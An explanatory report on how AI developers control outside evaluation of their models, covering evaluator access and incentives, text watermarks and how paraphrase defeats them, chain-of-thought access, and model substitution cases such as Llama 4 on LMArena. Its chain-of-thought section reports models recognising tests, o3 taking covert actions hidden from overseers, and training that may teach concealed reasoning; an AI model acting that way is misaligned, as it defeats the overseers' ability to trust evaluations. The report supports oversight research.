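# How AI developers' control over safety policies and access limits outside watchdogs

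## Why outside inspection of AI depends on the company inspected

Outside inspection of artificial intelligence is the testing of AI models, and of the companies that train them, by people who do not work for those companies. Most of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. These developers usually train the models and also run the services through which people use them. They write their own rules about what their models may do and hold nearly all the evidence on whether those rules work.

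AI evaluators, the outside organisations that test a developer's models or examine its safety practices, usually need the developer's permission, whereas food inspectors have a legal right to enter a kitchen. Developers take part voluntarily and keep most of the leverage over the terms, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for company-wide audits. Many of its authors work for evaluators and so have an interest in the outcome, but the terms of engagements that have become public support this description.

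### The layers of a safety policy

A developer's safety policy consists of all the rules and mechanisms it uses to limit what its model does or how people use it. The most basic of these is training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, the developer trains it further to refuse some requests and handle others with care. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before each conversation, normally hidden from the user. Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that screen what users type and what the main model writes, and block exchanges that look dangerous. Usage terms are the contract with customers about who may use the service and for what. The safety framework is a published statement of which capabilities the developer considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them.

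Developers can change some of these layers much faster than others. The timings below are typical, not measured, and vary by company.

| Layer | Who changes it | How fast | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Research teams | Days to months | Yes, if a new model name appears; a quiet update under the old name shows up only in repeated testing |
| System prompt | A few engineers or product staff | Minutes to hours | Sometimes, if behaviour shifts sharply or the text leaks |
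| Classifiers | Safety engineers | Hours for a new threshold, longer for retraining | Rarely; users see only that more or fewer requests fail |
| Usage terms | Lawyers and executives | Hours, once they agree | Yes for public terms, no for a private contract with a large customer |
| Safety framework | Senior executives, sometimes the board | Hours to publish, often months to draft | Yes for the wording, seldom for how the company applies it |

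A small team can change the system prompt and the classifiers in an afternoon, and outsiders have difficulty monitoring both. Evaluators also face changes that are even less visible. Brundage and colleagues list providers that switch to weaker or compressed models without telling anyone when their servers are overloaded, and updates during a test that invalidate the earlier results. Outsiders have few ways to check for such changes. One early project, stampr-AI, looks for changes in a model's "fingerprint" through the API, the interface that outside software uses to send requests to a model and receive its answers.

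A developer can also set the safeguards outside the model differently for different users. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* that when the two companies tested each other's public models in 2025, both relaxed some of these safeguards to keep them from interfering with the tests. They had a sensible reason and disclosed the change, but a tester who did not know about it could not have told whether a harmful answer came from weak training or a disabled classifier.

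### Who the watchdogs are

The field is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised non-profits and government bodies together employ a few hundred people full-time on this work.

Non-profits do much of the specialised testing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer, to judge whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. Commercial evaluators include auditors who check a developer's ordinary computer security and Accenture, a consultancy that has begun to embed evaluators at Anthropic. Governments have their own institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute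 and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, with deeper access than most private evaluators get, and have found problems that the developers then fixed.

Academics mostly work through the same public interface as paying customers. Journalists and campaign groups ask the least of the developer. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, grades companies in its AI Safety Index largely on what they publish. Reporters can also rely on former employees and leaked documents. Reuters, for example, saw an evaluation contract that is not public for its article *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Journalists and campaign groups do not need the developer's permission to write, but apart from leaks, they see roughly what everyone else sees.

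### Five forms of dependence

An evaluator who wants to see more first needs access to the model. The most limited kind is "black-box" access, where the tester sends in questions and reads the answers. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. "White-box" access opens the model's internals. Evaluators also need enough time. NPR found that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model before release and cut down its plans to fit, but then got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, testing often requires 20 business days or more.

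Outside evaluators also depend on developers for internal information, such as training data, incident logs, source code and access to the staff who made the decisions. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that evaluators rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic documentation of training. Developers have since shared somewhat more. In November, OpenAI announced that four assessors would get some of the material its own researchers use, including checkpoints (saved copies of a model at one moment of its training), source code and monitoring systems. This access would be "based on what each evaluation needs", according to a company statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

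An evaluator who has seen confidential material needs the developer's permission to publish it. Most evaluations run under private contracts negotiated case by case, and the contract Reuters saw can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR reviewed non-public evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and gave each company a say in which of that evidence METR could use publicly.

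The fourth need is money or computing credits, since thousands of test runs on a large model are expensive. The fifth is an invitation to return. Models change every few months, so an evaluator that isn't invited back soon has little to report. Brundage and colleagues think this creates an implicit pressure to avoid findings that could endanger continued access, even if no one at the developer makes a threat.

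### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An evaluator earns $200,000 for each engagement with a developer and hopes for five more, worth $1 million in all. If it finds a serious fault and publishes it, the chance of losing that future work rises by 40 percentage points, an expected loss of 0.4 × $1 million = $400,000. If it keeps quiet, there is a 10% risk that the fault comes to light anyway and costs it $2 million in damage to its reputation, an expected loss of 0.1 × $2 million = $200,000. The evaluator therefore expects to lose $200,000 less by keeping quiet.

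In general, an evaluator gains financially from silence when *d* × *V* is greater than *q* × *R*, where *d* is the added chance of losing future work by publishing, *V* is the value of that work, *q* is the chance of exposure and *R* is the value of the reputation at stake. The fee for the present job doesn't affect the comparison because the evaluator receives it either way. With the other numbers fixed, the evaluator would break even at a 20% chance of exposure, or with $4 million of reputation at risk. The simplest change is to reduce *d*. If the developer has no influence over who gets future work, *d* is zero, so publishing costs the evaluator nothing, while silence still has an expected cost of $200,000.

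In the inequality, *V* does not have to be a fee. A charity might charge nothing but be willing to spend $200,000 of its donors' money for each early look at an unreleased model, because its research and standing depend on such access. Five early looks are again worth $1 million, so the result is the same. METR is close to this case. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, but developers have given it access and computing credits. NPR reported METR's disclosure that its work with non-public models and its free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR thus acknowledges the incentive, but this is not evidence that it ever softened a finding.

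The example leaves out conscience, and it probably understates *R* for an organisation that has little to offer besides its credibility. The choice is also usually less stark than the example suggests, because an evaluator can soften its wording without staying silent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluators who hope for future work or grow close to the developer's staff have an incentive to soften their findings. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify. These can also push an evaluator towards harsher findings, for example if its donors expect alarming results.

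### What developers stand to lose and gain

Developers have real reasons to limit what outside assessors see. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum set out the industry's position that assessors should get the minimum information necessary, that companies should protect training data and model weights, and that an assessor should show it can keep secrets before it receives any. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Developers also fear that an evaluator's staff could carry trade secrets to a rival. Publishing how a safeguard works can help people get around it, and a detailed account of how a model might assist a biological attack is itself dangerous. Users' conversations may also contain medical, legal or family matters that they never agreed to show an outsider.

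The reasons companies give for secrecy are broad. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, one of its four assessors, lets the company withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Each ground is legitimate, but a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. In such a case, an outsider cannot tell whether the company refused out of prudence or convenience. Brundage and colleagues accept that some secrecy is necessary but argue that this need falls far short of explaining the present gaps. They suggest letting an auditor read the full version of a redacted document and state publicly whether the redactions were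 reasonable, which METR has done at least once.

The same developers also have reasons to want credible inspections. Large customers and government agencies would rather rely on a shared independent assessment than test a model themselves. Some insurers exclude AI-related harm because they cannot price it, and audits could supply the data they lack. In court, a record of independent review can help a company show that it took reasonable care. This is already relevant to OpenAI. ITPro reported that California sued the company in November 2026 and that the state's attorney general alleged some 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Careful companies also have a competitive reason to want audits, because without them a careless company can make the same safety claims while spending less.

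Each right of approval that a developer keeps over an inspection reduces its risk but also makes the inspection less useful to the developer, because a judge or an underwriter will discount a report that the developer could have shaped.

### Grading independence

People tend to speak of an evaluator as independent or not. Two works from 2026 break the idea into parts.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, separate authority over design (who decides what to test and how to score it) from authority over infrastructure (who controls the computers, data, funding and model access). They applied the distinction to twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI institutes. Teams that held design authority alone never reached more than partial independence. For example, the team behind Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages,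 built it by translating two existing English tests and published its results independently, but ran it on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through interfaces that the companies could close, with free credits from OpenAI. The two projects rated highly independent, Sunbird AI's and SAfriSenti, controlled both design and infrastructure. With so few cases, this is only a pattern, and Adan and colleagues concede that it follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. They also surveyed access programmes and found that researchers have to reapply to every one, and that none of the commercial providers discloses its terms on what researchers may publish.

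Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose an actual scale, designed for audits of AI agents. It runs from 0 to 3 on three axes:

- *Principal*, or who controls the auditor. Self-review scores 0, a second team in the same organisation 1, a separate organisation paid by the company under audit 2, and an auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access, 3.
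- *Substrate*, or whether the auditor's own AI tools share components with the system under audit. An auditor who uses the same model is likely to have the same blind spots.
- *Evidence*, or who could have altered the records. The system's own account of itself scores 0 and logs that the provider controls score 1. The higher grades require records that reveal tampering.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an evaluator who is hired by a developer and works from its ordinary logs cannot score above 1, even with excellent staff.

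In the paper's model, the chance that an audit finds and reports a fault is the probability of reporting it, which depends on who appoints the auditor (the principal), multiplied by the probability of catching it, which depends on the auditor's tools (the substrate). That chance falls to zero when the evidence is too weak to show that kind of fault. An auditor appointed by a regulator, with fully separate tools but only the provider's logs, would report 86% of one kind of fault that leaves a trace in those logs and 100% of the other. It would report none of the cases where an operator rewrote the log or two AI agents secretly coordinated. Changing who appoints the auditor therefore doesn't help with faults that the records cannot show.

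These percentages follow from numbers that Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed rather than measured. For instance, they assume that an auditor paid by the company under audit reports 90% of what it catches, but the evaluator in the invented example would report nothing if money were its only motive. Experiments can test how much pay matters in practice, and the best-known one studied pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The scale is also limited because a high evidence grade means only that nobody tampered with a record. An AI developer can still hand over genuine records and leave out the damaging ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander address this separately from the grade, by asking that each record come with a statement of what it covers and what it excludes.

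Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit can support. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. They place the best practice of early 2026 at level 1, recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

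## Watermarks and readable reasoning as tools that need the developer's help

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that readers don't notice but a detector can recognise. Teachers, journalists and researchers want watermarks to help them tell whether a machine wrote a text. Evaluators want to read a model's chain of thought to help them understand why the model acted as it did. Only the developer can supply the signals these tools rely on, and most customers would not notice if it stopped.

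### How a green-list watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and a typical model chooses from 50,000 or more. At each step the model gives every token a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a way to tilt that draw. With a secret key, it works like this:

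1. The software combines the key with the preceding token, or several preceding tokens, to produce a number.
2. That number starts a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. Anyone with the key and the preceding words can reproduce the split.
3. The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token, and the model then draws the next token as usual.
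4. A detector later recreates the lists for each position in a text and counts the green tokens. It needs the key but not the model.

The bonus has a large effect only when several next words are plausible. In one of the paper's experiments, it multiplied the odds of a green token by about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the model picks the green one 88% of the time. If a red word starts with a 99% probability, as "Obama" might after "Barack", its probability stays at or above 93%. Computer code and short factual answers are therefore only weakly watermarked.

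The detector turns its count into a score:

*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1−*γ*))

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the text, *G* is the number of green ones and *γ* is the green share of the vocabulary. The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens minus the number expected in unmarked text. The bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much the green count in unmarked text usually varies by chance.

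Suppose a text has 200 words, each word is one token, and half the vocabulary is green. Unmarked text would contain about 100 green words, give or take √50 ≈ 7.1. If the detector counts 140, the score is *z* = 40 / 7.1 ≈ 5.7. Fewer than one in 100 million unmarked texts would score that high by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of 4, which a 200-word text passes with 129 green words. About three in 100,000 unmarked texts would pass it. When they marked about 500 passages of 200 tokens from a small open model, 98.4% scored above the threshold.

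If the developer never adds the bonus, about 100 of the 200 words will be green by chance and *z* will be close to 0. The score will also be close to 0 if the developer marks the text but the tester has the wrong key, because the tester's lists are then unrelated to the ones the model used. The same is true if a person wrote the text. The tester therefore cannot tell from a low score which explanation is right.

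Users can also weaken the watermark by rewriting the text. If someone rewrites the second half of the passage that had 140 green words, the first half still has about 70 and the new half has about 50. The total of about 120 gives *z* ≈ 2.8, below the threshold.

Google and Anthropic use a different method, SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. In its standard form, it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and uses the key to replace the random numbers used to choose each token. The model draws several candidate tokens, the software scores each one based on the key and the preceding words, and a knockout tournament based on those scores selects the token. A detector with the key recalculates the scores and checks whether their average is higher than expected by chance. As with the green list, detection works only if the text carries the watermark and the detector has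 the key.

### The watermark OpenAI held back

In August 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had built a text watermark for ChatGPT but not released it. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*, the technology had been ready for nearly a year, and OpenAI confirmed the decision in a blog update. Digital Watch's *OpenAI delays release of anti-cheating tool* puts the watermark's reported effectiveness at 99.9% and says that staff had debated the idea since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Employees who supported release argued that the benefits outweighed the risks, since students could produce an essay in seconds.

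OpenAI had also surveyed its users. According to software developer Willison's (2024) blog summary of the report, 69% believed that cheating detection would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

The company publicly explained its decision in terms of harm rather than lost customers. A spokesperson quoted by Digital Trends called the method "technically promising" but said that bad actors could get around it and that it might disproportionately affect groups such as non-English speakers. Both concerns are reasonable, since translating a text into another language and back could remove the watermark, and people who use ChatGPT to polish their English are more exposed to false suspicion than people who don't need that help.

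The press accounts don't show how much the survey mattered, but its question about a rival without a watermark points to a real commercial problem. Willison concluded that a watermark from only one company would be ineffective, because cheats could use another model, and would put that company at a disadvantage. A rule that binds every provider reduces both problems.

### What the law requires

The European Union now has such a rule in Article 50(2) of its AI Act, which requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect them as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* notes that companies with existing systems had until 2 December. Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there's a catch* puts the maximum fine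 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* lists an exception to the duty for systems that assist with editing or do not substantially alter what the user put in. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, point out that the Act also requires marks to be reliable and robust only as far as technical feasibility, cost and the state of the art allow. This leaves room for dispute over whether a weak watermark complies.

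A voluntary Code of Practice describes how companies can meet the duty. It requires signatories to put an invisible watermark in text passages of 200 tokens or more, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). The European Commission listed 266 signatories on 18 November 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI is not on the list, but Article 50 applies to providers in the EU market whether or not they sign.

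Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude’s Text* reports that California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as the EU duty. As passed in 2024, the Act requires providers with more than a million monthly users to place hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio and to offer the public a free detection tool. It does not cover text.

### What developers offer

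By December 2026, three large developers were marking text, but on quite different terms. The details below come from *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) for Google, Anthropic's own *How Claude marks AI-generated content* for Claude, and Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* for OpenAI.

| Developer | Which text carries a mark | Who can use the detector |
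|---|---|---|
| Google | Text from Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | No public tool as of September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Text from supported Claude models, worldwide; some older models may not mark it reliably under non-default settings | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, media and independent researchers, and selected business customers |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible users in the EU; API customers elsewhere can switch the mark on for some models | Approved researchers and expert organisations, case by case |

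*How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Anthropic introduced the watermark to comply with EU law and applied it worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it by region. OpenAI announced its own system, textGrain, on 5 October and made it the default only in the EU, saying this would let it learn from real use. Customers outside the EU can still get unmarked text from ChatGPT, so the commercial problem from the 2023 survey has shrunk but remains.

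OpenAI's published tests show lower detection rates than the 99.9% reported in 2024. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. In a separate test on 400-token English passages, replacing a quarter of the words with synonyms cut detection from about 92% to 17%. The older figure may come from longer texts or a different error rate, so it is not directly comparable with these results.

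These results give OpenAI a good reason to be careful about who uses the detector. If schools ran it on a million essays that students had written themselves, a 1% error rate would produce 10,000 false alarms. An open detector would also let someone cheating keep editing until the watermark disappeared. For images and audio, by contrast, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a checker that anyone can use. Restricting the text detector also lets OpenAI choose who can check whether it is meeting its legal duty.

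### Testing a watermark without the key

*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) used only ordinary API access to test whether Claude's text carries the watermark that Anthropic says it does. The test relied on the fact that, with a fixed key, a watermark always pushes the model's next choice in the same direction after the same preceding words. Desyatirikov asked the model to copy a phrase such as "I ate", followed by a number, and to finish it with one of four fruits. If changing the number shifts the choice of fruit in the same way across many phrases, a watermark may be the cause.

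A published version of this test worked on an open model that Desyatirikov had marked himself, but it found nothing in ten configurations on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as marked. He then showed one way this could happen. SynthID-Text doesn't mark a word choice when the same preceding words have already appeared. Desyatirikov changed his open model so that words in the user's prompt also counted as having appeared. The mark stayed active in ordinary writing, but the test could no longer find it. Whether Anthropic's software works this way is unknown.

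He redesigned the test so that the model had to compose the number rather than copy it. On Fable, the share of answers naming the most common fruit now varied by 57 percentage points depending on the number. On Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, two Claude models not yet watermarked, it varied by 7 and 12 points. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some numbers than for others. This broke a condition he had set in advance, so he recorded the result as inconclusive. The share also varied by 59 points on an unwatermarked open model in the same kind of test, which shows that a watermark is not the only possible cause.

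By November, Anthropic listed the two comparison models as watermarked, and Desyatirikov tested them again. Sonnet 5 had gone from 12 points to 47, in a pattern much like Fable's, and it refused nothing. Haiku 4.5 had barely changed. He now considers a watermark the most plausible explanation for Fable's results, but writes that determining whether Fable's answers are watermarked requires Anthropic's detector, which he had asked to access. The main round of testing used about 13,000 answers and did not settle whether Fable was watermarked, while a detector with the key can often reach a result from a single passage of a few hundred words.

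A detector would not settle every dispute about watermarks. After Anthropic's announcement, users objected that the mark would make Claude's writing worse and could be used to identify them. Nemecek and colleagues sorted such claims by the evidence needed to test them. Anyone can check whether the text contains hidden characters, and this check supported Anthropic's statement that it does not. Outsiders would need matched answers from the same model with and without the mark to judge its effect on Claude's writing, and no developer has released these.

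Nemecek and colleagues could test only the open version of SynthID-Text, on two open models. For prose, the watermark made no more difference than changing the random numbers did. For code, it lowered one model's correctness by three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's, and the detector did little better than guessing.

Anthropic says its watermark cannot be traced to a person or organisation. But if a developer gave each customer a different key, it could identify the customer by checking which key matched the text. No one could tell from the text alone whether a developer used separate keys or a single shared one, so Nemecek and colleagues call for accredited auditors to examine how companies manage their keys. Delbianco and colleagues propose a certificate before a system goes on sale, signed reports from its detector and regular recalibration afterwards. They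 do not expect any watermark to withstand a determined effort to remove it.

### Why evaluators want the chain of thought

Evaluators read a model's chain of thought partly to find out whether it has noticed that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, its good result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes reading the chain of thought as a primary way to detect this "evaluation awareness". During tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all written that they might be under evaluation.

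Apollo and OpenAI jointly tested whether such remarks affect a model's behavior. They edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it took covert actions, meaning actions it hid from the people in charge. When they removed the remarks about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who saw only o3's answers could not have run this experiment. Apollo is one of OpenAI's outside assessors and would benefit from deeper access, but the experiment gives a concrete reason for its request.

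Developers usually show ordinary users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it cited user experience and competitive advantage among its reasons for doing this. A rival can use another model's written reasoning to train its own. For safety, OpenAI also wanted to be able to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to please users or comply with its policies, and such raw text may be unsuitable for the public.

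None of these reasons rules out showing the full text to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, but developers decide whether to share it. Apollo wants them to give outside evaluators the same access as their own testers unless they can show that such access is unnecessary.

Even the full text is incomplete evidence. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. Apollo therefore also asks for access to the model's internal states.

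### How reasoning becomes harder to read

Training can make the chain of thought less informative. If a developer rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to leave out the troubling passages without changing its behaviour. Apollo warns that safety training may produce models that are better at concealing their reasoning. This could happen unintentionally if a company just wants the text to look presentable.

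The model's design can have a similar effect. A typical reasoning model writes down intermediate steps and uses that text to continue. Other designs can do more of the work in internal numbers before producing any words. This could save time and computing, but it leaves less for an evaluator to read. A clean result is then ambiguous, as with a missing watermark, because the model may have had no troubling reasoning or may have had some without writing it down.

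In the summer of 2026, some employees of AI companies discussed efforts to build more opaque models, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report. On 1 September, the technology site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" in a post on X. He also raised concerns about starting an industry-wide race to build models nobody can monitor.

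### The case for a shared commitment

Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that summer for companies to avoid the change to more opaque models. In August, Mikita Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one, under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that prevent people from seeing a model's written reasoning. OpenAI later dismissed Balesni and two colleagues, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, which the three dispute. OpenAI's research leaders nevertheless said they agreed that preserving the ability to monitor models "requires an industrywide commitment, including from OpenAI".

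The argument for acting together resembles the one for watermarks. A company that rejects opaque designs on its own may lose customers to rivals if those designs are more capable or cheaper to run. If all the leading developers reject them, none falls behind the others, and evaluators keep a source of evidence that is hard to replace. The incentive to break such an agreement would grow with an opaque design's advantage, and one developer outside it could be enough to make the others reconsider. For watermarks, Article 50 put providers in the EU market under the same legal duty, whereas Greenblatt and Balesni proposed an agreement among the companies.

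Such an agreement would also be difficult to verify. Model designs are among the industry's most closely guarded secrets, and even Anthropic's agreement to give METR staff "employee-like access" excludes these designs because of the risk of leaks. An evaluator could instead measure how well a model's written reasoning predicts its behavior, without learning how the developer built the model. But the evaluator would need each new model's full chain of thought, which the developer can refuse to provide.

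## When the system tested is not the system in use

An evaluator who reads a model's full chain of thought still has to trust that it comes from the model the public uses. A request to an API contains little more than a model's name and a prompt. The company controls which model answers, and the text returned doesn't prove which one did. A test through an API therefore shows how the service handled the tester's requests at that time, and other customers may get something different.

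Model substitution means serving a different or altered model under the name that the user or tester asked for. A company may do this because its servers are overloaded, but it can also benefit from the switch. A model that refuses every doubtful request may do well in a safety test but annoy paying customers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer could therefore give evaluators one version and the public another. They do not accuse any developer of doing so.

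### Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into scores. A 100-point lead means that voters prefer the higher-ranked model about 64% of the time.

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. The announcement gave an LMArena score of 1417, enough for second place, but the score came from a different version that Meta had tuned for conversation and had not released. The announcement called that version an "experimental chat version", but a reader could easily assume the score was for the downloadable model.

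A few days later, LMArena said that Meta's reading of LMArena's policy did not match what it expected from companies, and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests, changed its policy and added the downloadable version, which ranked about 32nd. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants and that this one was optimised for chat. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, separately denied a rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Nobody disputes that the two versions differed, and LMArena could measure the difference because Meta had published the weights, which let others run exactly what the public received.

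Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the Llama 4 entry was part of a wider practice. LMArena had let some companies test several unreleased variants at once, under false names, and publish only the score they preferred. The paper examined data on 2 million contests between 243 models from 42 providers. Meta had tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard shortly before the Llama 4 release, and Google had tested ten in the first three months of 2025. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic laboratories. They also found that LMArena did not guarantee that the version it ranked was the one behind the company's public API.

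Choosing the best of several scores raises the result even if the variants are equally good, because every score contains some luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model without telling LMArena they were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the gap is consistent with chance, but a company free to choose would have published 1069. With such margins, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above its true level. Further votes after release would remove most of this luck, but the company would still benefit from having found out which of several different variants voters like best. In a second trial with two different variants of a larger model, the scores were 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them.

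Many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few contests. LMArena's co-founder Ion Stoica told TechCrunch that the study contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. LMArena said that it had written publicly about pre-release testing since March 2024, that any company could submit more models, and that companies choosing to submit fewer were not treated unfairly. It also rejected the proposal to publish every private score, because the public cannot check the results by trying unreleased models.

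That last objection has some merit, but LMArena could address it by publishing how many variants a company tried before choosing one. Readers could then discount a score that was the best of 27.

### A news feed that changed during an experiment

A company can also change a system while outsiders are studying it. In the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, Meta and 17 outside academics examined how the two platforms affected political attitudes. Meta covered the costs and supplied the data. The academics took no pay from the company, registered their analyses in advance and had final say over the content of their papers. However, Meta's staff handled the raw data, and Meta kept running the platforms.

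In one experiment, which Andrew Guess and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, thousands of consenting users spent three months from late September 2020 with a feed that showed the newest posts first. A control group kept the usual feed, ordered by Meta's algorithm. The newest-first feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources, but the researchers found no significant effect on political polarisation. Critics had long accused Meta of dividing the public, and Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, presented the project's first papers as further evidence that the platforms' key features do little by themselves to polarise people.

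Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's outside observer, judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but wrote in *Science* that it was not a model for future work because the academics had "independence by permission". He saw no sign that Meta had falsified anything. He was concerned that outsiders cannot tell what they are missing about a company's data and code, and that the company has little reason to tell them everything.

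In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues published a critique of the 2023 paper in *Science*. During the paper's three-month experiment, around the November 2020 election, Meta had introduced 63 emergency changes to Facebook, some of which altered the feed to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Using other data that Meta had released to researchers, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of views going to untrustworthy news fell by about a quarter. The control group had therefore used a version of the algorithmic feed with unusually little untrustworthy news. A reader of the 2023 paper could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation better than a newest-first feed does.

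Guess and colleagues replied that their results held for the period they had studied, and that they had warned in their paper that a different algorithm might have produced different results. They were right about the comparison, since both groups used Facebook during the same weeks and were assigned at random. The critique is about whether the result applies to Facebook at other times. Meta had publicly announced some of the emergency measures, but it could change the feed whenever it liked, and the academics could not keep it fixed or rerun the experiment under normal conditions.

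### How outsiders detect a substitute model

Researchers have spent more effort on a narrower question, which is whether a service that sells access to a particular model really runs it. Much of this work uses a method from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester sends a set of prompts to the service several times and sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model. The test then measures how similar the answers are, by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token:

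*D* = *S*(service, service) + *S*(copy, copy) − 2 × *S*(service, copy)

Here *S* is the average similarity of two answers drawn from the sources in brackets. If the service and the copy run the same model with the same settings, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from a single source, and *D* is close to zero. A large *D* means the sources differ. To decide what counts as large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and see how large *D* becomes by chance.

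With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically had a 77.4% chance of detecting that Gao and colleagues had compressed or watermarked a model. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 endpoints (each one provider's version of one model) from nine companies that offered Meta's open Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. A provider may have compressed the model to save memory, added a watermark or made a mistake in its software, so a difference does not prove fraud. However, the answers from some endpoints differed more from the real model's than those of an entirely different model would have.

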